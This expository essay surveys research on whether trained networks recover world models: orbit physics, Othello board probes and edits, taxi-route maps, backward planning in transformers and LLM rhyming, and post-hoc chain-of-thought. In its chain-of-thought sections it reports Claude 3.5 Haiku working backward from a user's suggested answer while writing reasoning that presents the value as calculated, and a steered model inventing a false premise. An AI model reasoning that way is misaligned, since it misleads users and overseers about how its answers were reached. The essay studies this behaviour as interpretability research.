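Sometimes no learner can recover the law from the data. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. If both forces equal 1 at distance 1, a planet that starts there at the right speed moves in exactly the same circle under either one. Even an endless, perfect recording of this circle isn't enough to tell which force is acting. However, a planet released from rest at distance 2 would accelerate inward at 1/4 under gravity and at 2 under the spring-like force.

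This does not explain why the network that Vafa and colleagues trained failed. Its data included elongated orbits at many distances, with the star at a focus of the ellipse, whereas a spring-like force would put the star at the center. The data therefore ruled out that force, but the training objective did not require the network to represent the correct one.

The short-context networks are evidence that learning to predict can lead to Newton's variables. Tokenization alone does not explain the ellipses, because networks without bins still learned them from long contexts. The most likely explanation combines the training objective with the network's design. When the context covers much of an orbit, fitting an ellipse predicts better than computing forces because it averages out errors, so training favors it. However, Liu and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment with 109 million weights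 and varied stars. Their data had one planet per orbit and the same value of GM throughout.

The program Vafa and colleagues used to generate their training data did not have to calculate a force. According to their appendix, they chose the size and elongation of each orbit at random and then solved Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on a known ellipse at a given time. A Keplerian network would therefore follow the causal structure of this program, though not that of a real solar system. Liu and colleagues also chose the ellipses first, but their program then computed each path from the force.

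In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu argues that several world models can be equally good when there is only one task. Fitting ellipses works for a planet and a star but fails for chaotic systems. Newton's laws cover both, so more varied tasks should favor them. This agrees with the theorem that many tasks can make it worthwhile to recover the hidden variables. Liu also advises against just shortening the context, because a network also has to predict things that depend on the distant past. Giving only some parts of the network a short context would avoid this problem. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, in which the training objective also requires the network's hidden states to yield force, energy and angular momentum.

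In other physical systems, networks have learned to follow a law without such help. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six video generators to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. A pendulum takes longer to complete a wider swing, 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. This effect contributed less than 1% of the squared movement in the training videos, but five of the six models reproduced it after seeing two seconds of motion. When the researchers changed the shaking halfway through, the best model followed the correct new motion in 60 of 63 cases. It was harder for the models to succeed by continuing a familiar curve, because the training videos contained many different kinds of shaking and the models could look back only two seconds at a time. The tests measured only the motion in the videos, so they don't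 show which variables the models use.

Changing the law itself is a harder test. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) describes networks that were trained on three bodies attracting one another and then had to predict the motion if gravity pushed the bodies apart. The networks that followed the new law were those whose designers had built in the strength of gravity as a separate factor in the force. Gravity was always attractive in the training data, so a network could predict that data perfectly without representing the direction of gravity as something that could change.

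## Othello boards and city maps

The choice of variables also shaped what researchers found in networks trained on the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs then change color. The record of a game lists only the squares where the players placed their discs.

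In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from such records. They gave it no board and no rules, and the 60 playable squares started out as 60 unrelated tokens. A program generated 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that open at C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

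The board position and the player to move determine the legal moves. The program that generates the games picks one of them, which changes the position. Since every game starts from the same position, the moves so far determine the board, so working out the board from the moves follows the causal direction. The network can still use different variables from the program or compute the board in a different order.

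### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. The network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

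*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a linear representation of the board in the same network by changing the labels. A disc was "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes for these labels were right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for the labels "black" and "white". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported almost the same accuracy and found that such a probe works even on a single-layer network. *MetaOthello* (2026) reported that the labels also work for networks trained on variants of the game.

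To see why the linear probe for black and white failed, let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *p* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A linear probe that has access to both computes a score *am* + *bp* + *k*, with weights *a*, *b* and *k* that it learns:

| Disc | Player to move | *m* | *p* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | *a* + *b* + *k* |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | −*a* − *b* + *k* |
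| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −*a* + *b* + *k* |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | *a* − *b* + *k* |

The two scores for black discs add up to 2*k*, and so do the two scores for white discs. No choice of weights can therefore give black discs consistently higher scores than white ones. The color is the product *m* × *p*, which a probe with a hidden layer can compute. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suspects that the successful nonlinear probe computed this product. A linear probe that Nanda trained to tell black from white on only one player's turns was nearly perfect, and it worked reasonably well on the other player's turns when its answers were reversed.

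The linear probe's failure was thus a false negative. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives a sense of how misleading it was by comparing each probe with a "floor", the accuracy that simple inputs alone allow. For Othello, the floor comes from recording who placed each disc and ignoring later changes of color. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, below this floor. The probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6%, which is 92% of the way from the floor to the best possible score.

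The network's labels are convenient because the rules are the same for both players. Nanda describes a neuron that responds when square C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the player's own (the numbering starts at zero). The three squares lie on a diagonal, so a move to C0 is legal because it would trap the disc on D1. If the network labeled discs as black or white, it would need two rules for each of the board's 1,036 such patterns, one for black's turn and one for white's.

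The drawback is that after every move, the label changes on each disc that kept its color. (A captured disc keeps its label, because its owner and the player to move both change.) A person who kept track of a game this way would have to relabel most of the discs each turn. A transformer computes the board afresh at each position in the sequence, so the relabeling takes little extra computation. Nanda and colleagues found parts of the attention layers that attend only to every second move, and so collect one player's moves.

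### Editing the board inside the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether the network uses its board representation to choose moves. They picked a position and a square, then adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed to a different state. If the edited board had, say, nine legal moves, they compared these with the network's nine most probable moves and counted both the missing and the wrongly included ones. Across 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For edited boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

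Nanda and colleagues did the same with simple vector addition. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

The edits are good evidence that later layers use the board representation, but they don't show whether the network labels discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours", because editing through either probe worked about equally well. Within a single turn, changing a disc from black to white always swaps "mine" and "yours" too.

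An interchange intervention between turns could distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose we copy into a game where white is about to move the activations that represent a black disc when black is about to move. The later layers should compute legal moves as if the disc were black if the activations represent its color, and as if it were white if the activations represent "mine".

### Many local rules

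*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But the network can't update the board as a person would, by taking the previous position and turning over the trapped discs, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, including at earlier moves. If the network finishes the board in layer 5, that layer can't start from the previous move's finished board, which was also computed in layer 5. Applying the rules one move at a time would take about one layer per move, for up to 60 moves, and this network has only eight layers.

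The network seems to use a large number of local rules instead. One neuron in its second layer responds when the last move was to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours", since the opponent has probably just captured discs there. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The neuron does not apply this rule elsewhere on the board. Hundreds of other neurons each detect patterns that make one move legal. Some respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which helps because moves to edge and corner squares are more often legal late in the game.

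Researchers who traced these rules in 2024 concluded that the network had probably learned a "bag of heuristics", though they could not rule out that it also contains one compact algorithm. The program that generated the games applies the same rule on every square, while the network has separate rules for different places. Kumar and colleagues would call this a fractured representation. The network could still represent the board accurately, because many fallible rules can combine to give an accurate result. It is also unclear whether a transformer could have implemented a much shorter solution.

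The timing of the computation challenges the two-step account more strongly. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer in which a probe read the whole board correctly with the earliest in which the network's most likely moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common toward the end. The result was similar when they checked only the squares that make the legal moves legal. When few squares are empty, simpler cues may be enough to identify the legal moves. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in the second half of the game still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network apparently uses both the board and some shortcuts.

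### Different boards with the same legal moves

Accuracy per square can overstate how well a network represents the whole board. If a probe is right on 99.6% of squares and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right on only about 77% of boards (0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77). Many of these errors may not matter for predicting the next move, because different boards can have the same legal moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues applied their inductive bias probe to Othello to find out which boards a network treats alike. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labeled examples, and repeated this with new labels. If m_D(x) is again the fine-tuned network's answer, here to a move sequence x, the two scores are

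respecting state = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) when x and x′ lead to the same board

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) when x and x′ lead to different boards

Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always answers 0 respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish any states, so neither score is enough by itself. The transformer's results were:

| | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
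|---|---|---|
| Without pretraining | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Pretrained to predict moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning to predict moves did not make the transformer more consistent on identical boards, and made it more likely to give different boards the same answer. The pretrained transformer was more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. Its score for distinguishing state was 0.458 for such pairs and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. But pairs with the same legal moves must have been rare, because the score for all pairs was 0.624, almost the same as for pairs with different legal moves. Confusing them therefore explains only a small part of the drop from 0.843.

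A simpler task also shows this tendency to confuse states with the same legal moves. An agent on a line of five positions can go left, go right or stay, but can't leave the line. The three middle positions allow the same moves, and a transformer trained on these walks was worse at telling them apart (0.626) than at telling apart positions that allow different moves (0.710).

Vafa, Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Networks with the Mamba architecture, an alternative to the transformer, often produced a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves. Such a board is good enough for the training objective, because the best prediction of the next random move depends only on which moves are legal. Two boards with the same legal moves now may allow different moves later, but the network still has the full list of moves played so far and can recompute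 the board from it. Representing the two boards identically in its last layers therefore doesn't have to make its later predictions worse.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the networks don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. Their test inputs were 210 ten-move openings, all reorderings of the same moves, so the scores are weak evidence about the rest of the game. Pretraining also helped the transformer a lot with some questions about the board, raising its accuracy at telling which color had more discs from 75% to 96%. A network can answer that question by adding up its representations of single squares, whereas a random label depends on the exact combination of all 64. The results are consistent with a network that can use information about most of the board but doesn't treat each complete position as a unit.

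### Taxi routes and the map behind them

Researchers often test whether a network has learned a game such as chess or Othello by measuring how often its predicted moves are legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show how easy this test can be to pass. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the columns are full. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, but it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

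They then trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, represented as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections.

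If two partial routes have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible. Vafa, Chen and colleagues checked whether the networks allowed the same ones, counting a turn as allowed if its probability was above 1%. They also took routes that had reached different states, and checked how many of the continuations that are possible from one but not the other the network could identify. Finally, they added detours, replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones:

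| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Same state, same continuations | Differences between states found | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with changed lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

(The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect.)

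When the experimenters intervened on routes by replacing only 1% of turns with detours, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes contained no such detours, so training did not reward giving them any probability. This may also explain why the network captured so few of the differences between states. It does not explain why the network allowed different continuations from the same state, since the shortest way onward doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

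Vafa, Chen and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the routes a network generated. Their algorithm kept the true intersections and added a false street only when a route could not be explained without one. For the network trained on random walks, the map contained streets labeled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map stayed much closer to the real one.

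However, this network also coped best with detours, still producing valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced. A badly distorted map is therefore not a reliable sign that a network will fail when conditions change. A few systematic errors may be enough to distort the map while rarely affecting any one trip.

Random data also helped in Othello. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested the network trained on random games and another that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained on championship games. The network trained on random games did well and kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves. The one trained on championship games usually failed to recognize that two openings led to the same board, and its play broke down as soon as the experimenters forced a move. Random play and random walks contain many of the moves that an expert or a planner would avoid, so a network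 trained on them has to learn which moves are possible as well as which are usual.

### Definitions of a learned world model

Whether these networks have a world model depends partly on the definition. Vafa, Chen and colleagues use a behavioral one, under which a network has recovered the world if it allows exactly the sequences the world allows. They prove that this is equivalent to getting the set of legal next steps right after every valid sequence. None of the trained networks fully meets this standard, although an enormous lookup table would.

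Li, Viégas and Wattenberg instead look inside the network. They require a simple function that reduces the world to a model state, such as a board, and another simple function that reads the same state from the activations. They then add conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The world model is "learned" if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input.
- It is "emergent" if no equally simple function can read it from the output.
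- It is "causally complete" if it fully determines the output, and merely "causal" if it affects some aspect of it.

The Othello board meets some of these conditions. Which squares are empty is a linear function of the list of moves, so with linear probes this part of the board is not "learned". Who owns each disc does seem to be learned, because captures depend on combinations of moves, and Garg's comparison with a simple baseline supports this. The board is also "emergent", since the legal moves don't determine it. But a network that kept only enough of the board to tell which moves are legal would fail this condition, so the evidence about merged boards matters here. The edits show that the board is causal. It is probably not causally complete, because the network sometimes computes the legal moves before the board, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg mention that the network also relies on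 brittle heuristics.

The definition doesn't determine which variables the network models. If the function that reads the activations has to be linear, the network has a model of "mine" and "yours" but not of black and white. If the function can have a hidden layer, the network has a model of both pairs. The inductive bias probe avoids this choice because it depends only on whether two sequences lead to the same state, not on how we label the discs.

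In the taxi networks, a linear probe could find the current intersection more than 90% of the time, compared with 10% in an untrained transformer, so the activations represent the taxi's location fairly well. Nobody overwrote this representation to see whether the next turn changed, so the experiments don't show that it affects the network's output. Even if it does, a network can represent the location correctly without correctly representing where each street leads. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately restrict their definition of a world model to states and leave the effects of actions for later work. Their definition therefore leaves out the taxi networks' main problem, since a network could meet it and still have a false map.

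There is also some evidence about the effects of actions in Othello. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted the probe's direction for one of these discs from the activations, the network's predictions moved toward the legal moves on a board where that disc had kept its color, and the errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. So the network represents and uses part of what a move does, even though it can't apply that change to a completed representation of the previous board.

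## Language models that work backwards from an ending or an answer

The taxi networks read a destination and then wrote a route from the starting point. A person planning such a trip might first trace it back from the destination. A transformer can do something similar because it runs through all its layers before it outputs each token, and in those layers it can work backwards from something that will appear only later in the text.

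### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found this strategy in a small transformer they had trained to find paths in trees. Each tree had 16 nodes, and every node had at most two children. The prompt listed the tree's edges, each as a parent and a child, followed by the goal (a node without children) and the root. The network had to output the path from the root to the goal. It had six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

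Suppose node 1 is the root of a tree, with children 2 and 3. The children of 2 are 4 and 5, those of 3 are 6 and 7, and the goal is 6. To choose correctly between 2 and 3 at the root, the network has to check the nodes below them, and in a larger tree the number of branches to check can double at every level. Working up from the goal requires no choices, because each node has only one parent. The parent of 6 is 3 and the parent of 3 is the root, so the path from the root goes to 3 first. For this reason, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) treats finding the path from goal to root as a subtask that a network has to solve before it can give the path from root to goal.

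The circuit works as follows:

1. Layer 1 copies each parent into its child's position in the list, so that this position holds the complete edge. It also copies the goal into the last position, where the network makes its prediction.
2. Layer 2 finds the edge whose child is the goal and copies the parent into the last position.
3. Layers 3 to 6 can do the same with the node that the previous layer found, each climbing one more level.

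In the example, layer 2 finds node 3 and layer 3 finds the root. The network outputs 3, then climbs from the goal again to choose the next node.

A linear probe supported this account of layer 1. Its score for reading an edge from the child's position rose from 0.11 out of 1 before the layer to 1.00 after it. To test the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a kind of interchange intervention that should leave the network's output unchanged if the account is correct. If the head in layer 3 only supplies the node two levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place. They made such swaps for every head, and the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

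Six layers can climb at most five edges, since layer 1 doesn't climb. On longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as those of commas, and later joins them to the path from the goal. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at these positions with activations from other trees, predictions hardly changed for paths of up to five edges but got worse for longer ones. The last two layers also favor children of the current node that have children of their own, which gives the network a reasonable guess when the climb doesn't reach the current node. The detailed analysis covered only prompts that listed the edges from the leaves up, although the training prompts listed them in random order.

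The climb follows the causal order in which the data was generated, even though it runs against the edges, which point from the root to the leaves. The program that generated the data drew a tree, picked a goal, and then worked out the path. The goal is one of the causes of the path, and the network also goes from the goal to the path. It reverses only the order of the text. If the edges instead recorded who had infected whom in an epidemic, the same circuit would be anti-causal, because it would trace an infection back to its source.

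### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Large language models are much harder to analyze. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Because a single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a substitute for the neurons, made up of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognizable, such as the word "rabbit".

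An attribution graph shows the features active on a given prompt, with arrows for how strongly each one promotes or suppresses the others and the output. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, introduces the method. The arrows describe the substitute model, which only approximates the original, so each graph is a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues tested these hypotheses by changing features in the original model. The method also takes as given which earlier positions the model attends to, so the graphs don't show why it attends to them. It gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples come from these successes.

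In one example, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose "rabbit" only at the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

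The researchers then suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green", trying each position in the prompt in turn. Only the intervention at the line break affected the last word. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, though one of the published successes ends in "hare". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the method missed the features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

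Although "like" comes before "rabbit" in the text, the network represents "rabbit" first, and that representation helps to cause "like". This is probably closer to how people write verse than choosing each word as it comes. Poets often pick a rhyme first and write toward it, so that the last word of a line is a cause of the words before it. A model trained on reversed text would see the rhyme before the rest of the line, but an ordinary model has to choose it in advance. If an ordinary model does this, it goes against the order of the text but follows the causal order, so "anti-causal" would be the wrong word here too.

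### Planning in models with public weights

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not publish its weights, so several groups have looked for planning in open models instead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The model's representation of a future word must cause it to output that word ("forward planning"), and must also cause it to write something earlier that fits the word ("backward planning").

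They first tested whether Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" by planning the next noun. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article is "an", because the noun will be "accountant". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always chose "a". The model with 14 billion weights usually chose "an" when it was correct, and features for the noun were active before it wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely, even in models with four and eight billion weights. The noun determines the article in English, so here too planning follows the causal order rather than the word order.

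The results were weaker for couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little planning. It retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first line only when it had nearly finished the second. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for this sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the words they wrote before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

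Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call planning a universal mechanism, based on 23 models with one to 32 billion weights. They took the average difference in activations between first lines ending in one sound and first lines ending in another, and added it at the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme and some of the words leading up to it. For example, a steered model continued "Soaring above" with "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing". They also removed the first line and the last word of each couplet and had the model supply the last word again. Every model they tested chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have contained hints of the rhyme.

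The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line can change which sound the model retrieves when it later attends to that word, so a new rhyme alone is weak evidence of planning. The changed words before the rhyme are better evidence, but they may reflect a plan for only the last few words. In the one model that Maar and colleagues examined closely, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme mattered mostly toward the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also sometimes found features for a coming word such as "night", which the model used to set up short phrases such as "in the night".

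Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether other models store the rhyme at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to. Linear probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word in the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, much better than probes at the next few words. Ma and Rui then took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one position, in all layers, from one prompt into the other, and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme:

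| Model | Copied at the last word of the first line | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Around layer 30, it transferred the rhyme there from the last word of the first line, mainly through five attention heads. A researcher using only probes would have wrongly concluded that the large Qwen and Llama models do the same. These models may still prepare for the rhyme while writing the second line, but they read it from the first line. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, though a larger one using average differences gave the same result.

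Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. When he injected a word there in Gemma 2 2B, the word began the next line in 703 of 720 samples but did not affect the rhyme. He also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. This produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin takes this to limit where the result for Claude applies, since his models were far smaller. But Llama-3.1-70B doesn't rely on the line break either, so size isn't the only factor.

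Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning late because it is hard to learn. A model has to learn both what word to aim for and how to prepare for it, and the preparation differs from task to task. Ordinary training also does little to reward preparation. The model always continues from the correct text, so if it fails to predict "an", it is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant". A model trained on its own outputs would have to continue from its mistakes, which might lead it to plan.

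### An intermediate step derived from the answer

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required it to find cos(23423) and multiply the result by 5. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. The prompt mentioned that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written reasoning, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4 when multiplied by 5. (The cosine is really about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, which gives 3.8.)

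In the attribution graph, features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to features for 4/5 = 0.8, which led to the output. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's answer for the cosine away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it always reached the correct answer, whatever the user suggested.

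The model's written calculation derives the answer from the cosine, but internally the model derived the cosine from the suggested answer. This is anti-causal in the strict sense, because the cosine comes before the answer in the calculation. The inference itself is not unreasonable, since an answer of 4 that the user had really calculated would be evidence of a cosine close to 0.8, just as wet ground is evidence of rain. But the written reasoning presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation, so a reader will take its agreement with the user's answer as confirmation, although the model chose the value to produce that agreement.

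The written 0.8 may still have caused the final 4, since the model can read its own text and multiply. An experimenter who changed only the written step might see the final answer change and conclude that the reasoning was faithful. Finding out where the step came from also requires changing the suggested answer. Even then, the experimenter wouldn't know why the model used the suggestion, because that depends on its attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

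### Answers that are settled before the reasoning ends

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines "post-hoc reasoning" as steps constructed to justify a predetermined answer. The definition combines two claims, that the answer was settled early and that it shaped the steps. The cosine example supports both, but most of the larger studies mainly support the first.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They trained linear probes on the activations just before the model began its reasoning, and scored them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The AUC was above 0.9 for almost every model on three of the four tasks. It was 0.69 to 0.88 on the fourth, logic puzzles, where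 written reasoning generally helped the most.

A probe could score well just because the question makes the eventual answer predictable, so Cox and colleagues also altered the reasoning. The models could often do without it. When it was replaced with an ellipsis, no more than 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But the reasoning could still change the models' early answers. When the researchers inserted reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers on a task about anachronisms.

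Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations toward the opposite answer while the model wrote. This flipped many answers, and it flipped more than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. In one case, the model invented the premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used it to support the wrong answer. In others, it gave true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. A representation of the answer can therefore shape the reasoning steps. But the pushes were applied at every token of the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the activations before the first word had already determined the steps.

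In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly required recall, probes could read the final answer from the activations long before someone monitoring the text could identify it. On difficult science questions that required several steps, the models did more genuine reasoning. The models changed course in writing almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift. Stopping the models once a probe predicted the answer with high confidence reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, with similar accuracy.

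The text that was cut off was largely unnecessary for the answer, but this does not mean the model worked backwards. It may have solved the problem in the first few steps and then kept writing. *Drop the Act* (2026) describes a training method for removing such unnecessary steps. In one of its examples, a model wrote six more steps after it could already give the right answer to a math problem. The earlier steps could still have produced that answer in the normal order.

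*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an attempt to create a model whose reasoning is known to be post-hoc. During training, each prompt contains the correct answer and asks for plausible reasoning that leads to it. The model learns to imitate the same reasoning as in ordinary training, so the wording need not reveal that its reasoning is post-hoc. The model could still ignore the supplied answer and solve the problem itself. Supplying a wrong answer, as Lindsey and colleagues did, would show whether the model's reasoning depends on the supplied answer.

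## Matching a network to an algorithm on indirect object sentences

The studies of rhymes and arithmetic started from a model's activations and worked towards an explanation. Researchers can also start with an explanation written as an algorithm and test whether the network matches it. A common test case is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave".

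One algorithm for the task labels the first name A and the second name B, then checks which one gives the drink. If B gives it, the names follow the pattern ABBA and the answer is A. If A gives it, the pattern is ABAB and the answer is B. In the example, A is Mary, B is John and the pattern is ABBA, so the algorithm outputs "Mary".

Suppose a program writes each test sentence by choosing two names and a pattern, then filling in a template. The pattern is then one of the causes of the words, so a network that works out the pattern from the words infers a cause from its effect. Whether a matching test can detect that the inference runs from effect to cause depends on what the test counts as a match.

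### The formal definition

An algorithm of this kind is a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A network fits the same description, with activations as its variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare a low-level system L, here the network, with a high-level one H, here the algorithm. The comparison needs two functions. The function τ translates the state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

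τ(Run(L with intervention *i*)) = Run(H with intervention ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that ω covers, where Run gives the values of all the variables at the end of the calculation. We can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and we must get the same values either way.

The simplest τ gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons. This often fails in trained networks, because they tend to spread a piece of information over many neurons that also carry other information. To deal with this, an alignment map φ converts a layer's activations *h* into an equally long list of new coordinates, φ(*h*), and each variable gets its own group of coordinates. The map has to be invertible so that we can change some coordinates and convert the list back into activations. Most researchers use a rotation, which makes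 each new coordinate a weighted sum of the activations.

An interchange intervention now combines the variable's coordinates from a source sentence with all other coordinates from a target sentence, converts the result back to activations with φ⁻¹, and runs the rest of the network from there.

Distributed alignment search finds φ by training. The experimenter picks a layer, decides how many coordinates each variable gets, and draws many pairs of sentences. For each pair, the algorithm determines what the output should be after the interchange. Gradient descent then adjusts φ, but not the network's weights, so that the network produces these outputs as often as possible. The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs for which the network's top answer after the interchange matches the algorithm's.

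### One interchange by hand

Suppose that a layer has only two neurons, and that the alignment map is the rotation

z₁ = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂
z₂ = −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂

The first coordinate, z₁, is −1 for ABBA and 1 for ABAB, and the second depends on the topic. Later layers output the first name if z₁ is negative and the second name if it is positive.

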